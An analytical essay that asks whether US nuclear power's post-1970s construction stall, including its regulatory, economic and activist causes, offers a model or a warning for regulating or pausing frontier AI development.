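# Could safety regulation stall frontier AI as it stalled US nuclear power?

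## What happened to US nuclear power, and why it comes up in debates about AI

The nuclear stall is the near-halt in US reactor construction after the late 1970s. Utilities and government agencies had ordered 259 reactors by the end of 1978. They ordered none in the next 25 years and cancelled almost half of the 259. The reactors still running produce close to a fifth of the country's electricity.

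Many writers blame safety regulation and public opposition for the stall in US nuclear power, so it has become a common example in a newer debate over whether governments could or should slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. How well the example applies to AI depends largely on what stopped in the nuclear industry, and when.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and its licences

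Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, chiefly to run the nuclear weapons programme and keep the technology secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and left the commission with three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), concludes that these jobs proved incompatible in a single agency, and that the AEC slowly lost its credibility on safety because it put weapons and promotion first. Some inside the commission feared too much regulation instead. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" might kill the technology at birth.

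A utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. The permit application described the site, the design, the safety features and the plan of operation. AEC staff reviewed it, then a panel of outside experts did, and the commissioners decided. The utility had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public, but did not yet have to supply final technical data. Once the plant was finished, the AEC checked it against the safety requirements and, if satisfied, granted a licence to load fuel and operate. This system let construction start early, while the technology was still young, but it left safety questions open during construction. A regulator who settled them later could demand changes to a half-built plant, a practice known as backfitting.

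Few utilities wanted a reactor until manufacturers began selling them at a loss. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the whole Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on it, and Westinghouse followed with similar offers. *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, in The New Atlantis, reports that the two companies lost more than a billion dollars on these contracts, that they then switched to contracts that passed the real costs on to the utilities, and that the utilities did not notice how high those costs were until the early 1970s. By then utilities had ordered many plants far larger than any in operation. The regulators could not keep up. Walker and Wellock report that between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about one year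 to more than 18 months.

Critics said the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives this as the reason it was created. President Nixon had also asked Congress, during the energy crisis of 1973–1974, for a new agency that could license reactors faster. Congress split the AEC in two, and in January 1975 the NRC took over licensing, with responsibility for safety and no duty to promote the industry.

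### When the orders stopped

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, from the federal government's energy statistics office, counts every reactor order, cancellation and permit by year.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Operable reactors at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 55 |
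| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 71 |

Orders peaked in 1973 and had almost stopped by 1975. The accident at Three Mile Island, which popular accounts often treat as the turning point, came in March 1979, four years later, so it cannot have started the stall. It may still have ended many projects. Of the 124 cancellations in the data, 53 came before 1979 and 71 in 1979 or later, though the annual figures do not show how many of the six in 1979 came before the accident.

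The NRC is not an obvious cause of the first drop either, since orders had already fallen by a third in the year before it opened. One cause unrelated to regulation was lower demand for electricity. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* quotes a government report on the industry that described an "entirely unexpected" fall in demand in 1974, as customers reacted to conservation appeals and higher bills. Utilities had ordered plants expecting demand to keep doubling roughly every ten years.

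Official forecasters had shared the expectation. In March 1973 the AEC projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of US electricity by 2000, down from an earlier estimate. The actual share was 19.8 percent.

That was still more than four times the share in 1973, because the stall affected new projects much more than those under way. Regulators granted 51 full-power operating licences between 1980 and 1996, and the number of operable reactors peaked at 112 in 1990. Output kept rising after that, even as some plants closed, because operators ran the remaining ones for more of the year. The average reactor produced 66 percent of its maximum possible output in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000.

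### "Nothing built from 1978 to 2023"

In a popular version of the story, the United States built no new nuclear plant between 1978 and 2023. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the likely consequences of advanced AI, opens *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* by asking the reader to imagine telling someone in 1978 that this would happen. He concedes in a footnote that the dates are "not quite fair", because 1978 is when construction began at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina, while 2023 is when the third reactor at Plant Vogtle in Georgia was completed.

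The gap between construction starts is shorter. Heninger dates the start of Vogtle 3 to 2013, which makes the gap 35 years. The Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024) dates the start of construction at the site to 2009, which makes it 31. The gap between completions is shorter still. Reactors kept opening throughout the 1980s, and a last few opened in the 1990s. About twenty years then passed before the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, opened Watts Bar 2 in 2016, having begun it in 1973. More accurately, the government issued its last two construction permits of the era in 1979, and no reactor that broke ground after 1978 was completed until Vogtle 3.

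Vogtle gave other utilities little reason to build reactors of their own. Its owners expected the two new reactors to cost $14 billion and open in 2016 and 2017. The reactors cost more than $30 billion and opened in July 2023 and April 2024. The NRC had licensed them under a newer procedure, available since 1989, that combines the construction permit and the operating licence, so the old two-step system cannot have been the only problem.

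The stall shows signs of easing. In September 2026, after a 14-month review, the NRC permitted the Tennessee Valley Authority to build a small reactor at its Clinch River site (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Approves Construction of Nation’s First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). In November it approved four more small units at a Dow site in Texas (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). But permits do not guarantee working reactors. The first era produced 177 construction permits and only 132 full-power licences.

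### How the opposition worked

Fallout from weapons tests had made low doses of radiation front-page news by the late 1950s, and the first serious protests against power plants followed soon after. In 1963 New Yorkers objected to a reactor proposed for Ravenswood, in the middle of the city. In California, protesters fought a plant planned for Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas fault. Neither was built. Both campaigns focused on a particular site and a hazard that was easy to picture.

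National organisations such as Friends of the Earth and the Union of Concerned Scientists seem to have had more varied origins than AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) suggests. That case study, by Heninger, describes them as products of local protests that spread from Bodega Bay. According to Walker and Wellock, the Union of Concerned Scientists began in 1969 as a protest against the misuse of technology in general and took up reactors afterwards. Friends of the Earth came out of a quarrel inside the Sierra Club, a large conservation group. According to Palladium's *How America Lost the Atomic Age*, a combative pro-nuclear essay, David Brower left the club in 1969 because it was willing to compromise over the Diablo Canyon plant in California.

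National groups could contest the rules for every plant at once, and the AEC gave them reasons to. In tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water flowed out of the simulated break without reaching the model core. The model was tiny and differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress. When the results came out, the Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the AEC's hastily written cooling standards, and some scientists at the government's own laboratories shared the group's doubts. The hearings that followed took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

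Opponents of nuclear power also went to court. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. Environmentalists sued the AEC over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's narrow reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". According to Palladium, the AEC then suspended all new licensing while it rewrote its procedures. Opponents could also win without a verdict. Utilities that had refused to install cooling towers, which keep hot water out of rivers, agreed to install them once they found that lawsuits and delays cost more than the towers.

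At least one leader of the movement described this as a strategy. Michael McCloskey, then executive director of the Sierra Club, said in 1974 that a campaign about hazards would "supply a rationale for increasing regulation" and add to the industry's costs. The remark, quoted in Palladium, is much stronger evidence of his intent than of the campaign's effect. Heninger's case study finds that the movement never defeated nuclear power outright in national politics. In his account, stricter safety rules stalled the industry, and he leaves open whether activists planned it that way.

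### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and let cooling water escape. The control panel did not clearly show the operators what was happening. According to *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* in The New Atlantis, they mistook the loss of water for a leak they already knew about and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, very little radioactivity escaped, and studies over the next two decades found no rise in cancer attributable to the accident. But for several days officials contradicted one another about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, and about 144,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days before the accident.

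One poll afterwards found, for the first time, more people against building new reactors than in favour, though most still did not want to close the existing ones. The NRC stopped granting operating licences and did not issue another full-power licence until August 1980. It also wrote new rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning.

The planning rule gave opponents a new way to block a plant. Each utility now had to work with state and local authorities on an evacuation plan for the ten miles around its plant, and the NRC could not force those authorities to take part. New York State refused to cooperate over Shoreham, a completed plant on Long Island, and the plant's owner eventually agreed never to run it commercially in return for concessions from the state. Massachusetts tried the same with Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire. But the NRC changed its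 rule to accept a plan from the utility alone, and Seabrook got its licence in 1990, 17 years after its owners had applied to build it.

The explosion at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, on 26 April 1986 was far worse. Operators had switched off safety systems for a test and lost control of a reactor that had no containment building, and the radioactive plume spread across much of Europe. Estimates of the eventual deaths run from about 200 to 985,000, largely because they differ on whether to count a tiny added cancer risk across a very large population and on how far to trust Soviet records. American reactors had a different design and had containment buildings, but in a US poll that May, 78 percent of respondents opposed building more nuclear plants. Utilities had already gone eight years without ordering a plant, so public hostility after the two accidents helps explain why orders did not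 resume, but explains much less about why they stopped.

### A precedent with two readings

The people who cite this history in debates about AI come mostly from three overlapping communities. LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, where members have debated the dangers of advanced AI since its early years. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of them work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Progress studies is a movement of people who study what causes and obstructs technological and economic progress, and who write mostly on blogs.

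Some people in the AI debate take the nuclear stall as a model. Heninger argues that ordinary rules and agencies were able to halt reactor building in a rich democracy while the rest of the economy carried on. If so, an AI pause (a halt to the development of more capable AI) might not require a catastrophe or a world police state. Others take the stall as a warning. They think the United States gave up a steady, low-carbon source of electricity because its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was held responsible for accidents but not for a lack of new plants. Josiah Neeley of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told The New Atlantis that the NRC would not count it as a failure if no new plant ever came online.

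Both camps tend to assume that regulation caused the nuclear stall, but the collapse in reactor orders between 1973 and 1975 makes that harder to take for granted. They disagree about whether a similar stall would be desirable for AI, which depends on how dangerous AI is and how much good a delay would prevent. Whether a stall is achievable is a separate question that depends on chips, companies and rival governments, so someone who wants one may still have to conclude that it cannot happen.

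## How safety rules raised the cost of reactors, and how much of the stall they explain

One version of the regulatory argument used in debates about AI comes from Jack Devanney's book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), which Jason Crawford (2021), who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, summarized in a long review. Devanney holds that reactors could be both safe and cheap, and that rules based on an exaggerated fear of radiation made them expensive. His argument is about construction costs, which make up 60 to 80 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). US construction costs fell through the 1950s and 1960s and began to rise around 1970.

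### From radiation doses to construction bills

Devanney's argument begins with the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe dose. On this model, a dose does the same harm whether a person receives it in a second or over twenty years. Devanney thinks biology contradicts this, because cells repair broken DNA within hours and fail mainly when breaks occur faster than they can repair them. He cites Albert Stevens, whom doctors injected with plutonium after wrongly diagnosing terminal cancer. Stevens absorbed 64 sieverts over more than twenty years, at least ten times the dose that would have killed him if received all at once, and died of heart failure at 79. Crawford warns that much of this is Devanney's own reading of the research, and that the original papers do not always reach the same conclusion.

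Radiation scientists who defend LNT mostly argue that harm from very small doses would be almost impossible to observe, rather than claiming to have observed it. A short exposure of 1,000 millisieverts raises the chance of a fatal cancer by about 5 percentage points, according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024). Under LNT, 10 millisieverts, a little more than a chest CT scan, would raise it by 0.05 points, or five extra deaths among 10,000 people, about 4,000 of whom would develop cancer anyway. Defenders therefore extrapolate from higher doses, where the harm is measurable. A committee of the US National Academies endorsed the linear model in 2006, and the NRC rejected petitions to abandon it in 2021. Devanney's proposed replacement, an S-shaped curve, also has no threshold, but it puts the risk at low doses orders of magnitude lower than LNT does.

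If every dose of radiation does some harm, every reduction does some good, so a regulator needs another way to decide when doses are low enough. The US standard is ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". Devanney argues that in practice regulators have treated as "reasonable" whatever the industry could afford while staying roughly competitive with other kinds of power. In his account, a cheaper way to build reactors would only give the regulator room to ask for more, so nuclear power could never undercut its rivals. This reading is harsh, since under the NRC's definition of ALARA, plant operators are to weigh the cost of an improvement against its benefit, which sets some limit, though not a fixed number.

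The regulatory ratchet is the tendency of rules to be added or tightened but seldom removed. Oil prices tripled between 1969 and 1973, and demand for both coal and nuclear plants jumped. Coal became more expensive because companies opened poorer mines and paid higher wages, then cheaper again when the boom ended. Devanney says that nuclear companies in a hurry for approval stopped resisting new requirements, and that those requirements stayed in place after the boom. One plant needed 670,000 yards of cable in 1973 and almost twice as much by 1978, partly because regulators would not allow several signals to share a wire. From 1972, designers also had to assume that a main coolant pipe could instantly break all the way through, which Devanney says steel pipes cannot do.

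Neither rule follows directly from LNT or ALARA, because the rules concern accidents, not routine doses. Devanney links them to LNT and ALARA by arguing that people who fear the smallest dose will treat any release as a catastrophe and pay almost anything to prevent one. But regulators sometimes had good reasons, unrelated to fear of small doses, to tighten accident rules. In 1975, a worker checking a seal with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables that served several safety systems. The NRC responded with new fire rules. According to the Institute for Progress, early designers had largely overlooked earthquakes and tornadoes.

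New rules did the most damage when they were applied to half-built plants, a practice called backfitting. Devanney's main example is the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. Work began in 1968, and the plant was due to open in 1973 at a cost of $300 million. It opened in 1981 and cost $1.7 billion. A 1974 study by Congress's audit office found 23 places where parts of the plant had to be "torn out and rebuilt or added because of required changes". Those 23 changes cannot explain the whole overrun, because the auditors reported seven years before the plant opened. Inflation also explains some of the overrun, since US consumer prices roughly doubled between 1973 and 1981.

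Delay adds cost even when nobody rebuilds anything, because the builder pays interest on a plant that earns nothing. Suppose a builder spends a total of C at an even pace over T years and borrows at interest rate r. A dollar spent at time t gathers interest for the remaining T − t years and becomes e^(r(T − t)) dollars by opening day. Adding up all the dollars gives a final bill of

C(e^(rT) − 1)/(rT).

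At 8 percent interest, the bill is about 1.23C after the 5 years planned for Sequoyah's construction and about 1.76C after the 13 years it actually took. The longer schedule makes the same plant 43 percent more expensive. This illustration does not reproduce Sequoyah's accounts. On the original $300 million budget, 43 percent is about $130 million, less than a tenth of the overrun. Most of the overrun therefore came from extra work, higher prices and the interest on both.

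### What the regulator had to gain

Devanney blames the incentives of the NRC's staff, not hostility to nuclear power, which he thinks most of them joined because they like. Like other critics, he says the agency is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for new plants. It also charges applicants close to $300 an hour to review their designs, so he thinks delay brings in revenue. He would replace the fee with a tax on each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, which would give the agency a stake in the industry's growth.

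The argument about blame is more convincing than the argument about fees. Congress sets the NRC's budget, so reviewers cannot raise it just by working slowly. The agency has also benefited from expected growth in nuclear power. When a wave of applications seemed likely in the early 2000s, Congress raised the agency's budget by two-thirds, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), and the agency shrank again when the wave did not come.

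Devanney also accuses the nuclear industry of telling the public that a serious release would virtually never happen, and of checking paperwork instead of welds. At the end of his review, Crawford said that he found the book's arguments compelling but did not yet know enough to evaluate them fully, and he asked for good counterarguments. He also wanted to know how much of the cost was financing, and what difference it made that the law guaranteed some utilities' profits.

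Some effective altruists have objected to how people in AI debates use this material. They complain that a confident claim about a whole industry rests on one author, Devanney, whose book was not peer-reviewed and whose company, ThorCon, designs reactors. They add that the industry seems to put more hope in small, factory-built reactors than in fighting the rules. Other effective altruists, including people who work on energy policy, reply that a financial interest is weak grounds for dismissing an argument. They accept that regulation was not the only cause of the stall but think over-regulation still played a large part. The objection is a fair criticism of how people argue, but the case does not depend on Devanney. Several groups of researchers have studied reactor costs without relying on his book.

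### What the cost studies found

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus assembled the largest set of cost figures, covering 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all those built worldwide. The figures are overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. Two of the three worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank. Its summary of the study, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, presents the United States as an outlier and concludes that reactors have no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

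US reactor costs had nearly tripled before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports from the same data that costs rose by 190 percent among the 48 reactors that began construction from 1967 and were finished before the accident. Reactors that were under construction at the time and opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of the earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build, according to Roger Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026). Because these figures leave out interest, Pielke attributes the difference to redesign and physical rework. He calls mid-construction rule changes the best-documented cause of the US increase. The NRC and its predecessor had 21 guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978.

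But the same rules did not affect every plant equally. St Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, took six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt, while other reactors under construction at the time approached $11,000. Utilities could evidently still build reactors at a tolerable price under the NRC's rules in that period, though few did.

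Two groups of researchers criticized the 2016 study. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, object that costs without interest mean little for projects that take a decade. They add that, of the study's seven countries, only South Korea saw costs clearly fall in the modern era, and that its figures came from the national nuclear utility and were not independently audited. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, note that interest made up 46 percent of the upfront cost of an average US reactor, close to the 43 percent after 13 years in the illustration above. In their sample of 180 reactors in seven countries, more than 97 percent went over budget. The average overrun was 117 percent, compared with 71 percent for dams and 8 percent for wind farms.

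If reactors run over budget under almost every government, the US regulator cannot be the whole explanation. But costs rose much more in some countries than in others. The French and Chinese figures below come from *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from Pielke's digest of the 2016 data.

| Country | How overnight costs changed |
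|---|---|
| United States | From about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for some plants finished after 1979 |
| France | At least doubled between the 1960s and the 2000s |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 per kilowatt for most reactors begun in the 1970s, $2,200–5,700 from the 1980s |
| South Korea | From about $3,500 per kilowatt for the first reactor to $1,690 for those begun in 1997, then up slightly |
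| China | Halved by the early 2000s, then roughly stable |

Liu and colleagues attribute China's record mostly to domestically made components, some of which cost half as much as imports, and also to cheap state finance and stable rules. China added safety features after the Fukushima accident of 2011 without a jump in costs, so strict rules may do less harm than rules that keep changing. The comparison with the United States is rough because Chinese and South Korean wages are lower. A single state-backed company can also repeat one design, whereas the United States had four manufacturers and dozens of designs.

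### How much of the increase was regulation?

The most detailed attempt to break down the increase by cause is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team first looked at 107 US plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design did not lower costs. In three of the four standard designs they examined, the first plant was the cheapest.

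They then split the cost of one common type of plant into 61 items and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. This figure doesn't show how much of the increase was due to regulation, because the government database behind it doesn't quantify the causes. It lists new safety rules among them, along with designers' reactions to the rules, poor lead times and low morale.

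The study's estimate for regulation covers only the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. The researchers modelled its cost from design drawings for 1976, 1987 and 2017 and sorted the changes by cause. Safety inspectors and procedures interfered with construction, which accounted for about 30 percent of the cost increase. Redesign accounted for about another 30 percent, much of it because a new cooling system needed a steel shell five times as thick. Most of the rest came from a decline in workers' performance that no rule had directly required.

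The 30 percent figure is for the containment building, whose direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total, but writers often apply it more widely. The Institute for Progress, for example, applies it to the cost of whole plants between 1976 and 1988. Even for the containment building, the share due to safety rules could be higher than 30 percent, since safety was one of the aims of the redesign and rule changes may have lowered morale and productivity. A 1980 study that the Institute for Progress also cites estimates that new regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176 percent. If that is right, rules caused most of the increase before Three Mile Island. The two estimates can't be averaged because they cover different years and count different things.

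Evidence from building sites is just as hard to divide between regulation and other causes. In a 1980 survey, workers at nuclear plants lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 to crowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 to redoing work. Only the redone work, the smallest of these losses, is an obvious effect of backfitting, but a late change to a pipe can also leave the next crew idle with the wrong parts. Paperwork also added to costs. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that quality-control requirements account for 41 percent of the cost of structural steel in a nuclear plant, even though it is often the same steel that other builders use.

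### Two hundred missing reactors

Poberejsky and Gex estimated how many reactors the United States would have had without the Three Mile Island accident. They used a method called synthetic control, which here compares the US reactor fleet with a weighted average of other countries' fleets. They chose the weights so that the average matched the US fleet before the accident in 1979, then followed the average forward. By 2020 the synthetic United States had 284 reactors and the real one had 96, a gap of 188.

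The estimate is probably too high. The researchers left out Belgium, Spain and Sweden because those countries had also tightened their rules and cut back on construction. The remaining comparison countries kept building, which makes the US slowdown look more unusual than it was. The match before the accident was also loose. In 1970 the United States had 78 reactors in their data, while the synthetic version had 49. The method also attributes everything that happened after 1979 to the accident, although utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975. Even a perfect estimate would measure the effect of the accident, including public fear and investors' worries, and not the effect of regulation.

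### Other reasons to stop building

Slower growth in electricity demand explains the timing of the collapse in reactor orders better than regulation does. When demand unexpectedly fell in 1974, utilities had too many plants on order. Rising costs made reactors the obvious ones to cancel, so demand and regulation both contributed to the collapse.

Interest rates also rose steeply in the late 1970s. In the illustration above, a 13-year project costs 1.76C at 8 percent and 2.41C at 12 percent. High rates increase the cost of any delay the regulator causes, even though the regulator isn't responsible for the rates.

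Cheap natural gas helps explain why builders did not return to nuclear power, though it came too late to explain the stall in the 1970s. The Cato Institute calculated in 2022 that even if a new US reactor cost $4,000 per kilowatt, less than half the recent price, its electricity would be more expensive than a gas plant's under every official price forecast Cato used. The Regulatory Review's *Why U.S. Nuclear Licensing Moves So Slowly* (2026) lists gas, financing costs and changes in electricity markets among its economic explanations.

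Poor management shows most clearly at Plant Vogtle. Pielke cites a Department of Energy report that attributes its overruns to an unfinished design, late deliveries, inexperienced workers and parts that failed tests 40 to 80 percent of the time. Regulation also contributed. In 2009 the NRC required new designs to withstand the impact of an airliner, seven years after the manufacturer had applied for approval of Vogtle's design. And the workers were inexperienced because the country had not built reactors for 30 years, so whatever first stopped construction also contributed to Vogtle's overruns.

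With only about thirty countries to compare and at least as many possible causes, statistics will never settle how much each cause mattered. But rule changes were a major reason, and perhaps the largest, why plants begun around 1970 cost so much, and those costs deterred utilities from ordering reactors for decades. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* accuses progressive supporters of nuclear power of denying, out of dislike for deregulation, that regulation had any significant effect. The evidence rules out both that denial and the simple story that regulators destroyed a healthy industry. Rule changes do not explain why orders collapsed so suddenly when they did.

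### Can the ratchet turn back?

US nuclear rules have loosened before. In 2000 the NRC adopted a new system for overseeing running plants that focuses on measured performance and the largest risks. In 2019 Congress told the agency to create a licensing route for new kinds of reactor. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 went further and made efficiency a legal duty for the NRC. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026) treats the definition of "efficient" and the consequences if the NRC falls short as open questions.

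President Trump added pressure in May 2025 by ordering the NRC to rewrite its rules, decide on new applications within 18 months and reconsider both LNT and ALARA, the first two links in Devanney's chain. AI was one of the reasons. A companion order called for reactors to power AI data centres, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were already investing in nuclear power for theirs. The government aims to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050.

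The ADVANCE Act is law, but a presidential order cannot change the NRC's rules by itself. The commission has to propose each change, consider public comments and defend the result if someone sues. According to the American Nuclear Society's article, legal scrutiny is likely and the agency should prepare for it. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, say that White House orders threaten the NRC's independence.

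There is also some evidence that slower reviews improve safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that a 1 percent longer wait for an operating licence was associated with 0.4 percent fewer reported minor safety incidents at the plant each month. This is a correlation, and careful owners may both take longer over their applications and run safer plants. But it is a reason not to assume that all the lost time was wasted.

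Reviews have become faster. The NRC reviewed the small reactor at Clinch River in 14 months, compared with an average of six years for a combined licence, according to the second part of Pielke's article. This comparison overstates the improvement, because a combined licence covers both construction and operation, while Clinch River received only a construction permit and still needs a licence to operate. Pielke also estimates that each extra year of review adds $700 million to a $10 billion project at 7 percent interest. He applies the interest to the full sum, although the builder won't have borrowed most of it by then, so a faster review probably saves less.

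Politicians can evidently loosen safety rules when they want more electricity and large companies want to buy it, although it took them about half a century to try this hard. It is still unclear whether looser rules make reactors cheaper. Nobody has yet built any of the small reactors that the NRC approved in autumn 2026, and their builders face the same shortage of experienced workers and suppliers that Vogtle's did.

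## Is the nuclear stall a model for AI or a warning?

Even people who agree that the United States overregulated nuclear reactors disagree about whether regulating AI as strictly would be a mistake, because AI might kill everyone.

### Bad rules on purpose

People were proposing ways to regulate AI research long before today's systems existed. LessWrong's reference page *Regulation and AI Risk* cites a 2012 proposal for review boards like those that oversee medical research, and a 2015 proposal for government funding of approved projects. Both would have let careful research continue, whereas Matthew Lowenstein's *The Regulatory Option* (2022) proposed obstructing all AI research. Lowenstein assumed that companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, before anyone solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to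 pursue the goals people intend. On that assumption, he put humanity's chance of survival near zero and thought almost any delay was worthwhile.

Lowenstein proposed "An FDA for Artificial Intelligence", named after the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. He argued that regulation rarely helps consumers or workers but is very good at stalling growth. Most errors in a drug law block something useful, so its drafters have to get the details right, but someone who wants to block AI can welcome errors such as vague wording, favours to special interests and long forms about the effect on jobs. He guessed that a sufficiently arbitrary bureaucracy would halt AGI indefinitely in at least 5 percent of possible worlds, but he offered no calculation.

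In a follow-up comment, Lowenstein calls the agency a Federal AI Regulatory Commission and draws the comparison with nuclear power. He writes that regulators harm the public by impeding production, and one of his examples is that the NRC doesn't let anyone build reactors. But if AI threatens extinction, he argues, impeding production is the goal. If nuclear power really were as dangerous as its opponents believe, an obstructive regulator would be "your best friend". So he wants AI regulation to have the same effect as nuclear regulation, even though he rejects the fears about nuclear power.

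Other LessWrong users replied that bad rules might stop the wrong people. Lowenstein conceded that a large company such as Google DeepMind could pay for compliance staff and barely slow down, while research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small group that works on alignment, might become illegal. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, makes the same point with a fictional scene in which a regulator refuses computing time for a harmless experiment on how AI systems work but approves defence contractors' requests.

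Another pseudonymous user, Norman Borlaug, also called for deliberate overregulation, in *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that the most careful companies would be the most likely to comply, and so would lose the lead that gave them time for safety work. They added that if China caught up, American politicians might rush to speed AI up. A year later, the user wrote that the post had been emotional and not very careful, and suggested requiring developers to make new systems reasonably interpretable, so that people can tell how the systems reach their outputs.

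Lowenstein answered the objection about China by arguing that a delay of even a few years would be well worth the effort, and that governments tend to copy each other's regulations. The evidence from nuclear power is mixed on the second claim. Belgium, Spain and Sweden tightened their rules and cut back on construction as the United States did, but South Korea and China kept building.

### Restraint as an ordinary event

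Lowenstein presented obstruction as a desperate measure, but Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that holding back a technology is common. She lists valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her entry for nuclear power is only the words "Nuclear energy", so the essay adds no evidence about what caused the stall.

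Grace also disputes the broader belief that economic pressure always wins. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She also objects to treating a temporary delay as worthless. But she takes no firm view on whether anyone should slow AI. She thinks the first guess should be a strong "probably", and that people should think hard before they dismiss the idea. Her broad definition of slowing includes moving researchers from riskier projects to safer ones, which has little in common with what happened to reactors.

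Heninger's essay for AI Impacts relies much more on the nuclear case. Someone told in 1978 that the industry would stall might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state, none of which happened. Heninger thinks people who expect disaster from a halt to AI are making the same error. He cites other long pauses, such as the near-disappearance of trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. He concedes that most technologies never face a ban, and that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. His examples make a long stall in AI believable, but we can't use them to estimate its probability because he doesn't count the failed attempts to stall a technology.

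He also argues that invention happens in a few cities and seldom moves abroad when regulation crushes it. He notes that countries building reactors today still use designs developed before 1970. This is evidence that reactor invention slowed worldwide, but not that construction did.

### What the stall cost

Heninger also produced a figure that supports the other side. In his nuclear case study for AI Impacts, he estimated what the United States loses each year because reactors are too expensive to build. The country uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. He supposes that nuclear power takes over 20 percent of that from coal and that, under better rules, it costs $20 less per megawatt-hour. A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours, so the saving is

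0.20 × 4,000 × 1,000,000 × $20 = $16 billion a year.

That is about 4 percent of what Americans spend on electricity. The $20 figure is the least reliable part. It rests partly on Devanney's claim that reactors could produce electricity for $30 per megawatt-hour, compared with $50 for coal. Heninger takes these prices from Crawford's review, which he cites only on nuclear power.

In a second calculation, Heninger starts with a US nuclear price of $150 and assumes that construction accounts for 80 percent of it, or $120. South Korea builds for a quarter of the US cost. Matching that would cut construction to $30 and the total to $60, compared with $70 to $160 for coal in the same set of estimates. But South Korea's lower costs are not all due to its rules, so better US rules might not close the whole gap.

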